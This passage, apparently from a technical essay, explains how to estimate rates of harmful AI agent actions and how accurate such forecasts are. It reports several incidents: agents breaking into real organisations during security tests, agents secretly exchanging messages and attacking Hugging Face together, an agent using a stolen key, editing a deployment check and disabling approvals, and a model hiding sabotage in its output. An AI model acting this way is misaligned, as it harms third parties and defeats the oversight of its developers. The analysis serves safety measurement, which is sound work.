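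Unrealistic tests have the same effect, as do changes in the agent's work since the company sampled its logs. Missed kinds of opportunity are harder to allow for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, assuming the test inputs are a random sample of deployment inputs. For the running example, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit. If all 276 recorded opportunities fit the company's existing types, other types could still make up about 1.1% of opportunities. If the agent always deleted data in those, they would add 33 deletions a month. This allowance doesn't cover opportunities that both the classifier and the reviewers failed to recognise.

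If the company knows the direction and size of an error, it should correct the estimate. Otherwise, it can give each systematic error its own factor and add the squares as before. The last two factors below are judgements.

| Source of error | 95% factor each way | Squared error on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of q and p | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Tests unlike real work | 4 | 0.50 |
| Changed traffic | 1.5 | 0.04 |
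| All | 5.9 | 0.82 |

The range is now 13 to 443 deletions a month, which does not yet allow for kinds of opportunity the company missed. The company should publish this range alongside the sampling range of 27 to 211 and the table, so that readers who disagree with the factor of 4 can substitute their own. Once the company has compared earlier estimates with real outcomes, it can use the errors it observed instead of guessing.

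The table also gives a reason to spend money on making the tests more realistic rather than on running more of them. Running 2,000 tests instead of 200 would reduce the overall factor only from 5.9 to 4.8. Making the tests realistic enough to halve the factor of 4 would reduce the overall factor to 3.7.

These factors are difficult to choose, and people tend to make them too small. Language models may not be a good substitute for human judgement here. When Murray and colleagues asked about more capable AI systems, human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes in their estimates, but language models standing in for the experts did not.

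A continuous range is a poor way to express some errors, such as a wrong assumption about the tree's structure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance recommends repeating the calculation under each credible alternative and checking whether the decision changes. For instance, if the agent's work were divided as in the previous section, the estimate would be 345 deletions a month, well outside the sampling range. For failures nobody has thought of, the guidance relies on safety margins, several layers of protection and continued monitoring.

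### Mean or median

On the log scale, the range of 13 to 443 is symmetric around 75, which is the median. The mean is higher because the large values raise it more than the small ones lower it. If s is the combined error on the log scale and the errors follow a bell curve there,

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

With s² = 0.82, the mean is 113 deletions a month. With sampling error alone it would be 86.

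The mean of a product can be far larger than its median. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) studied the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They repeatedly picked one published estimate of each factor at random and multiplied them. The results had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. Multiplying single best guesses hides this spread, including a substantial chance that the galaxy contains no other civilisation.

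The mean is the right figure for expected losses. If each deletion costs $1,000 and a safeguard that prevents all of them costs $90,000 a month, the estimated monthly saving before paying for the safeguard is $75,000 using the median and $113,000 using the mean. A company that can absorb the occasional bad outcome should use the mean and buy the safeguard. The median is the level that the rate is equally likely to be above or below. To judge whether the rate could be intolerable, the company needs an upper percentile. US nuclear regulators mostly compare means with their guidelines, and in typical reactor studies the mean lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile.

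*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies the method of Sandberg and colleagues to AI catastrophe and argues that "means are misleading" for such products. It uses a survey of 42 people about six steps towards a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, while the geometric mean of 5,000 products of randomly combined answers was 1.6%. About half of the products were below 3%, so the essay concludes that the risk is probably low. But about 5% of them were 50% or higher, and these account for much of the expected harm. The 1.6% is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention, although the spread can help decide what to investigate.

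### Whether such a wide range is any use

The top of the range from 13 to 443 is about 35 times the bottom, and a manager could reasonably object that a range this wide could support almost any decision. A narrower range would be easier to use, but the company doesn't know enough to justify one.

Many decisions depend only on whether the rate is above some limit. Suppose the company would restrict the agent's access at 10 deletions a month. The chance that the true rate is above that limit is about 99%, so the company should act now. If the limit were 1,000, the chance would be about 0.2%. The decision is unclear only for limits near the middle of the range. At a limit of 100, the chance is 38%, and the company has to gather better evidence or decide how much risk it will accept.

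Two versions of an agent can be compared even when the estimates of their monthly totals are very uncertain. If both versions meet the same opportunities, q cancels out of the ratio of their rates, so only errors in p affect it. If the old version deletes data in 25 of 1,000 tests and the new one in 10 of 1,000, the ratio is 0.4, with a 95% range of 0.19 to 0.83, so the new version very probably deletes data less often. Unrealistic tests don't affect this result if they raise or lower both rates by the same factor, but they can reverse it if the new version is better at recognising tests and behaves well only in them.

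## Checking the estimate by replaying real traffic

A company can check q × p by estimating the incident rate without splitting it into q and p. It runs the new model on a random sample of real past episodes and counts how often the model takes the action. Because this doesn't require defining an opportunity, the count includes actions that a definition would have missed. It also reflects any link between q and p. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested mainly on ChatGPT conversations but also on coding agents.

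### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
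5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The third step can find problems that q × p misses because nobody had thought to define them. In the period studied, the researchers knew of one new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release afterwards, their automated search found this behaviour. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

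Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' errors. If a grader misses half of all violations, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be half the true rate, so they will still match.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards, having made the simulation more realistic. They froze the revised forecasts on 20 April 2026 and did not look at the outcomes until the next day. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

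### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers used data from three earlier models to convert the failure rates into forecasts. For each type of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of a model's failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of its failure rate in ordinary use.

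When the real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so they could not show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

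The other simple forecast was that each behaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, and it was harder to beat. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
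| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the first three changes well. But it predicted that made-up facts would fall when they rose, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Over all 20 behaviours, it was no better than assuming no change. The p-value (unrelated to the propensity p) was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance 66% of the time. Made-up facts counted most against the simulation in that test, followed by calculator hacking.

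The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 others. When a rate barely changes, the no-change forecast is nearly right, so the simulation's errors usually make it the less accurate of the two. A company can't choose the better method for each behaviour in advance, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change. The simulation is more useful for warning of large changes than for precisely estimating stable rates.

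### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying it on conversations from its own deployment:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / replay on old traffic)

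The first ratio on the right measures the error due to the setting, because the model and the traffic are the same in both rates. The second measures the error due to changed traffic, because only the conversations differ. If one ratio is 2 and the other is 0.5, the errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

The largest errors came mostly from the setting. With a perfectly faithful setting, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the setting must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product. They have since corrected this.

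These two errors roughly correspond to errors in p and q. An unfaithful setting makes the estimate of p wrong, because the model faces the right situations but responds differently. A change in traffic makes the estimate of q out of date, because the situations now occur more or less often. The two errors separate less cleanly for agents, because the simulated tools also affect which situations arise. In the running example, if the simulated database never returned a failed update, the replays would contain no ambiguous clean-ups, and the unfaithful setting would distort the estimate of q.

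Before releasing a new model, a company can measure the error due to the setting by replaying the old model on its own traffic and comparing its behaviour in the replay with its original behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that this test on GPT-5.5 found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour in ChatGPT. OpenAI also forecast changes by comparing simulations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel.

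Changes in traffic are harder to measure in advance. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, but now think using only the most recent ones may work better.

### Whether models recognise a replay

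The researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full text of real conversations, replays and constructed tests, and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays to be evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the constructed tests. The constructed tests often had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

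A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so the researchers also looked for reasoning about grading or oversight. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replays, and between 0.8% and 76% of constructed tests, depending on the type of test. Replaying ordinary chats therefore avoids much of the bias that evaluation awareness can introduce into p.

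### Replaying agents with simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change outside systems. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm that the company is trying to predict. For about 120,000 coding episodes by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model write the tools' replies. They gave it four kinds of help:

- the log of the original episode, including any tool failures
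- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same episode and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without this help and in 49.5% with all of it (50% would be chance). When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the recorded ones.

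OpenAI now uses these replays to forecast serious misbehaviour. It rates an action as severity 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. Deleting cloud data without asking is one example. In replays of internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 took more of these actions than GPT-5.5, and its monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size.

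OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or about 1 in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, the user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages.

These replays were easier to recognise as simulations than the chats were. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original episodes, which came from several models. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so tests that the models openly recognised don't seem to explain the difference. The judge picked Astra's simulated episodes as real 42.6% of the time, down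 from 49.5% in the earlier study, though some of the drop may be because this judge was a newer model.

The counts also depend on the monitor that assigns severity. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that its monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher in 97.6% of checks on 21 real episodes that staff had rated as severity 3. For 63 borderline episodes, the figure was 69%.

### Replays from public conversations

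Outside researchers can't use a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

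Many outsiders also can't see a model's reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognise deception. Without it, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents behave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five models and looked separately at the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. Prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so an outsider estimating how often agents destroy data would do better to start from public coding logs. However, someone with private data would first have to check that those logs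 give accurate forecasts.

### Actions too rare to count

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

The rate in the running example is 7.5 in a million episodes, or 1 in 133,000. Replaying 200,000 episodes would produce 1.5 deletions on average, with a 22% chance of none. At $1.50 an episode, the replay would cost $300,000 and hardly narrow the estimate.

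Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the skew, as importance weights do. They haven't yet tried this in deployment simulation. This sampling would not help if a new model's tools created dangerous situations that no past conversation contains.

### Using both methods

The company can still use replays to test the methods behind q × p by applying those methods to a milder action that happens often enough to count. In the running example, this could be unauthorised deletion of test copies of a database. Agents might do this for the same reasons they would delete production data, but they would do it more often, partly because more of them have access to test copies.

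1. **Estimate the milder action's rate by splitting it.** The company uses the same classifier and reviewers as before, and builds the tests in the same way. Suppose 2% of episodes contain an opportunity and the agent deletes a test copy in 10 of 200 tests. The estimate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%, or 10 deletions in 10,000 episodes.
2. **Count the same action in replays.** The company replays 10,000 random episodes from the user's instruction onwards, with simulated tools, for about $15,000. Starting this early lets the agent create or avoid its own opportunities. Suppose it deletes a test copy in 30 episodes.
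3. **Check whether chance could explain the gap.** The relative errors are about 0.31 for p, 0.04 for q (if it comes from 40,000 logs) and 0.18 for the replay count. Combined as in the previous section, they give a 95% factor of about 2. The replay count is 3 times the estimate, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. **Find the factor that is wrong.** Reviewers apply the written definition of an opportunity to the replays, without seeing what the agent did next.

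| In 10,000 episodes | Split estimate | Replays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an opportunity | 200 | 205 | 1.03 |
| Share of those with a deletion | 5% | 14.1% (29 of 205) | 2.8 |
| Deletions without an opportunity | 0 | 1 | |
| All deletions | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |

The estimate of q was accurate and leakage was small, so nearly all the gap comes from p. The company can next sort the 205 opportunities into the same types as the tests. If the agent's rate within each type matches the tests, the company gave the types the wrong weights. If the rates differ, either the tests or the replays are unrealistic. To find out which, the company can replay the old model on its own logs. If the old model deletes test copies about as often in replays as it did in real use, the replays are probably sound and the tests need fixing.

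If the replays had instead contained 600 opportunities, the problem would have been in q. Either the new model creates more of its own opportunities than the old one, or the company miscounted them in the logs. Replaying the old model can separate these explanations too. Changed traffic can't cause a gap between the two estimates, because both use past episodes. Its effect will show up only when the company compares the estimates with real use after release. For that comparison, the company has to keep its measuring tools the same or rerun the forecast with the new ones. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime.

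The company could correct its estimate for production data in the same way, multiplying 75 deletions a month by 2.8 to get 210, if the tests underestimate the more serious action by the same factor. OpenAI's results show that mild and severe misbehaviour don't always change together. GPT-5.5 had somewhat more low-severity misbehaviour than GPT-5.4, but both had a severity-3 rate of 0.01%. Flags at severity 1 or 2 were 30% less common for Astra than for Sol, and flags at severity 3 or above were 53% less common, but flags for searching for credentials were more common. The milder action should therefore be as similar as possible to the severe one.

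Comparing several milder actions gives a better idea of how far the correction can be trusted. Suppose that for five of them, the replay count is 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.8 times the split estimate. The geometric mean of these ratios is about 1.45, which would raise the estimate for production data to 109 deletions a month. Given how much the five ratios vary, the ratio for another action of the same kind could differ from 1.45 by a factor of about 5 in either direction. This is more than the factor of 4 the company assumed for unrealistic tests in the previous section. With 20 comparisons and the same variation, the factor would be about 3.2.

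## Two incidents of 2026 worked through

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Their instructions did not limit where they could look.

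Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Staff found three incidents in six of these runs. Four of the six runs were by Claude Opus 4.7, all in the same exercise and against the same company. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model accounted for one each.

The search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, and one contained a fourth incident, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records more closely. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

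Finding all four is only weak evidence that the scan reliably finds such incidents. If it had a 47% chance of detecting each one, it would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about these four when it widened the search, so they may have been easier to find than incidents it didn't know about.

### Why 6 in 141,006 is neither q nor p

6 / 141,006 = 0.0000426, or 43 in a million runs

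This figure leaves out every run in which an agent had the opportunity and passed it up, so q among these tests is at least 43 in a million. The two would be equal only if agents took every opportunity.

The 0.0043% figure equals p only if internet access alone counts as an opportunity and all 141,006 runs really had access, which would make q 100%. But access gave most agents no reason to attack a real company. In three of the four incidents, the agent had failed to break into its intended target or could no longer reach it. If an opportunity also requires a reason to look elsewhere, most of the 141,006 runs probably don't belong in the denominator of p.

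The figure is an incident rate for this group of tests only. The table shows how much the rate depends on which runs are counted.

| Runs in the denominator | Runs with an incident | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 reviewed first | 6 | 43 |
| 9.2 million sent to closer review | 7 | 0.76 |
| 481 million scanned | 7 | 0.015 |

The first rate is almost 3,000 times the last, although six of the seven runs are the same. None of the three is a rate for deployed agents, which are seldom told to break into anything. Adding the fourth incident to the first row, to give 7 in 141,006, would be wrong because the denominator would also have to include the set of runs it came from, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of that set. The share of records sent to closer review, 1.9%, isn't q, because a web address in a log doesn't mean that the agent could reach the site or had any reason to attack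 it.

The six runs also carry less information than six independent incidents would. For six independent events, the 95% range is 2.2 to 13.1, or 16 to 93 per million runs. If the three exercises are the independent events, with two runs each on average, the range is wider, at 9 to 124 per million runs. The exercises may not be independent either, because one outside company built them all and the same kind of mistake left them online.

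### Rebuilding the situation to measure p

To measure how often its models would take such an opportunity, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag exercises that an agent could solve only by going outside the stated scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the agent did any of several things, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, 82% were severely harmful for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Five other models ranged from 12% (Sonnet 5) to 39% (Opus 4.8), with Opus 4.7 at 22%.

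Anthropic advises caution about these rates because an automated tester was trying to draw out misbehaviour and the models described the setting as fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed that those it dealt with were bots or actors.

If a model believes a test is fake, the estimate of p can be too high. But Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly during the real incident that it was in a simulation, so discarding every test run in which a model writes this would remove some of the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

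Anthropic also doesn't know how often the conditions in the test, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in deployment. Without that frequency, q, the 82% can't be converted into an incident rate. If such conditions arose in 1 in 1,000 episodes, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action in 820 episodes per million, but if they arose in 1 in 10 million, the rate would be 0.08 per million.

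A test on the real internet gave a much lower rate for the same model than the simulation's 82%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag test in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The tasks and the criteria for harm differed, so the gap doesn't measure how unrealistic the simulation was, but it is a reason not to use 82% alone.

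A definition of an opportunity for these exercises should also specify whether the agent has a working way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

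### Working back to q

When an incident rate and a value of p are available, the formula can be turned around:

q = incident rate / p

The number of runs with an opportunity is then 6/p. The table uses four of the measured values of p.

| Value of p | Where it comes from | Runs with an opportunity | Implied q, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Mythos 5, simulated exercise | 7 | 52 |
| 31% | Opus 5, simulated exercise | 19 | 137 |
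| 21% | Mythos 5, AISI's test | 29 | 203 |
| 12% | Sonnet 5, simulated exercise | 50 | 355 |

On these figures, between 7 and 50 of the 141,006 runs contained an opportunity. This estimate is only an illustration, because the incidents and the values of p come from different mixtures of models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, for example, caused none of the six incidents.

Dividing each model's incidents by that model's own rate gives a better estimate. Opus 4.7's four runs imply 4/0.22 = 18 opportunities, and Mythos 5's one run implies 1/0.82 = 1.2. Anthropic didn't report a rate for the research model in the simulated exercise. If its rate was between 12% and 82%, its one run implies 1.2 to 8.3 opportunities, which brings the total to between 21 and 28. However, a single incident is very little evidence about any one model. Calculating q for each model would also require knowing how many of the 141,006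 runs each model had.

The tests don't match the incidents closely either, and the differences push in opposite directions:

- The simulated exercises stated which systems were in scope, and the original instructions did not. Since Opus 4.7 mostly held back when replays made its lack of permission clear, the true p in the incidents may have been higher than in the tests, which would mean fewer opportunities.
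- The real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the simulated ones were shorter, they offered fewer chances to misbehave, which would also make their p too low.
- The automated tester pushed for misbehaviour, and the simulated exercises counted acts such as faking an identity, which are milder than entering a company's systems. Both would make the tests' p too high, so the true number of opportunities would be larger.

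The implied q is also no evidence that the estimate of p behind it is right, because multiplying the two always gives 43 in a million, even if p is badly wrong. Reviewers can check p by counting opportunities directly. If they found 600 opportunities among the 141,006 runs, p would be 1%, and the simulated exercises would have greatly overstated p. If the table is right, a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain on average only about 0.5 to 3.5 opportunities, so reviewers should concentrate on runs in which the intended target failed or the agent contacted an outside address.

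Even a good estimate of q from these runs would apply only to tests of this kind. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally accompany its released models, so an estimate of harm in deployment would need a separate branch for them. When Anthropic later ran Claude Code's automated check on the three incidents it had studied in depth, it concluded that the check would have caught two.

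### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages. A group of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

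The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, a research organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The figure of 700 is approximate because it comes from a language model that classified the transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

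The agents didn't decide independently. On 11 July, one agent made a breakthrough in the attack, and another confirmed it on the board. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Early on 12 July, many of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, and the count might have been higher if those runs had continued.

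### One shared opportunity or 1,200 trials

Treating the 1,200 agents as independent trials gives p = 700/1,200 = 58%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 61%. That interval is much too narrow, because the agents were reading the same messages and reacting to the same discovery.

The earlier correction for repeated runs of one scenario also applies here, and it shows how quickly the information shrinks. All 1,200 agents form one group, and ρ is the correlation between them.

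| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 56% to 61% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 48% to 68% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30% to 82% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12% to 93% |
| 1 | 1 | almost no limit |

Estimating ρ requires comparing several groups, and there was only one. The jump from 20% to over 90% suggests that ρ was high, so it is safer to treat the episode as one shared opportunity that the group took. One success in one trial rules out few values of p, since even a p of 5% would produce it one time in 20.

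The 58% also has the wrong denominator, because some of the 1,200 agents may have finished before the attack began and so never had the chance to join. Among agents that were on the board at the time, over 90% joined. That is useful evidence about what these models do when many other agents are already taking part, but weak evidence about what an agent does alone. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the break-in in which a single agent could find notes left by others, and none of its eight production models attacked. The simulation used a different company's models and a different set-up, so the two results can both be right.

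The choice of reading has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (the published account doesn't give the exact number). Treating them as independent gives

q = 1,200 / 30,000 = 4%

incident rate = 0.04 × 0.583 = 2.3% of episodes

Each later launch of the same size should then produce about 700 attackers, nearly always between 650 and 750. If the opportunity is shared, most launches might produce none and a few might produce hundreds. For example, if 1 launch in 20 led to a break-in like this one and the rest had no attackers, the average would be 35 attackers per launch, or 0.12% of episodes.

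The July data can't distinguish a break-in frequency of 1 in 20 launches from 1 in 2. People investigated this launch because it went wrong, so counting it as one break-in in one launch would be as misleading as calculating a rate from a list of incidents. Estimating the frequency also requires the number of similar launches that ended without a break-in.

The number of agents launched together also matters more when they can share a discovery. Suppose each agent has a chance a of making the discovery that starts an attack. The chance that at least one of N agents makes it is

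1 − (1 − a)^N

The table uses an invented value of 1 in 10,000 for a and assumes that, once an attack starts, the same share of agents joins it as in July.

| Agents launched together | Chance of an attack | Attackers if it happens | Average attackers, shared opportunity | Average attackers, independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 95% | 700 | 665 | 700 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 70 | 18 | 70 |
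| 300 | 3% | 7 | 0.2 | 7 |

If agents acted independently, a tenth as many agents would mean a tenth as many attackers on average, but with a shared opportunity the average falls from 665 to 18. Ten groups of 3,000 that really couldn't communicate with each other would still have a 95% chance of at least one attack in total, but the average number of attackers would fall from 665 to about 180. An estimate of q from small tests would therefore be too low for a large launch, even with the same model and tasks.

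The harm to Hugging Face depends more on the number of break-ins than on the number of agents involved, because 700 agents attacking one company together don't do 700 times the damage of one. A developer deciding whether to run another large test should therefore estimate the chance of a break-in per launch. It can split that chance into the chance that agents find a way to communicate, the chance that one of them then finds a way into an outside system, and the share that join in.

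We have more evidence about the first of these than the second. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI erased one on 6 July and restarted its experiments the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. These models seem to have often found a way to communicate. A list of their permissions made before the launch would not have included this opportunity, because the agents created it themselves.

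## Whether safety training changes the taking of chances or the seeking of them

Opportunity-seeking is behaviour by which an agent creates its own opportunities. An agent might search for credentials, widen its task or break out of its sandbox. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, first had to find a way to exchange messages. In one replay that OpenAI describes, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy. In another, Astra set up a helper agent to run every hour, switched on every available action for it and turned off approval for individual actions. Those permissions would have created chances in later episodes too.

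Safety training can therefore reduce incidents in two ways. The agent may take fewer of the chances it has, which lowers p, or it may seek fewer chances, which lowers q. To separate these effects, an estimator can divide q into the share of episodes in which the environment supplies an opportunity and the share in which the only opportunities are ones the agent brought about:

q = supplied share + sought share

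incident rate = supplied share × p for supplied chances + sought share × p for sought chances

The two values of p may differ, because an agent that has hunted for a password probably has a use for it in mind. The sought share also depends on the agent's skill:

sought share = (1 − supplied share) × chance that the agent looks × chance that it finds something

Suppose the agent in the running example brought about 500 of its 3,000 monthly opportunities. The table shows three changes that would each reduce deletions from 75 a month to 50. The last column shows what would happen if the company then gave the agent a new job in which the environment supplied 25,000 opportunities a month.

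| Change | Supplied chances | Sought chances | Deletions a month | Deletions in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500, taken 2% of the time | 500, taken 5% of the time | 75 | 525 |
| The company removes half the supplied chances | 1,250 at 2% | 500 at 5% | 50 | 525 |
| The agent stops seeking chances | 2,500 at 2% | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| The agent takes a third fewer chances | 2,500 at 1.33% | 500 at 3.33% | 50 | 350 |

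If safety training stops an agent from seeking chances but not from taking them, the agent is almost as dangerous in the new job as one with no safety training. The company could not have predicted this from its incident count, which was 50 in all three cases.

In UK AISI's sabotage tests, described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage but sometimes continued another model's. AISI also examined the cases where the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of these, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Continued sabotage could therefore be hard to notice. AISI doesn't know whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it in situations it hasn't tested.

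### Testing the same model before and after training

A developer can distinguish safety training's effect on taking chances from its effect on seeking them by running two kinds of test on the same model before and after the training. A supplied-chance test gives the agent an opportunity to take a severe action, while an open-environment test requires the agent to find or create one.

For the running example, both tests could begin with a failed update that leaves ambiguous tables. In the supplied-chance test, the agent already holds the production password. In the open-environment test, the password is in a settings file that the agent has no reason to open for its task. Testers record whether the agent gets the password and whether it then deletes the tables. There are four possible patterns if neither rate rises:

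| Deletions in the supplied-chance test | Deletions in the open-environment test | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | The agent takes fewer chances and may also seek fewer |
| No change | Fall | The agent seeks fewer chances but is as dangerous as before when it has one |
| Fall | No change | The agent declines chances like those in the supplied test, but it seeks more of them or still takes the ones it finds for itself |
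| No change | No change | Training had no effect that these tests could detect |

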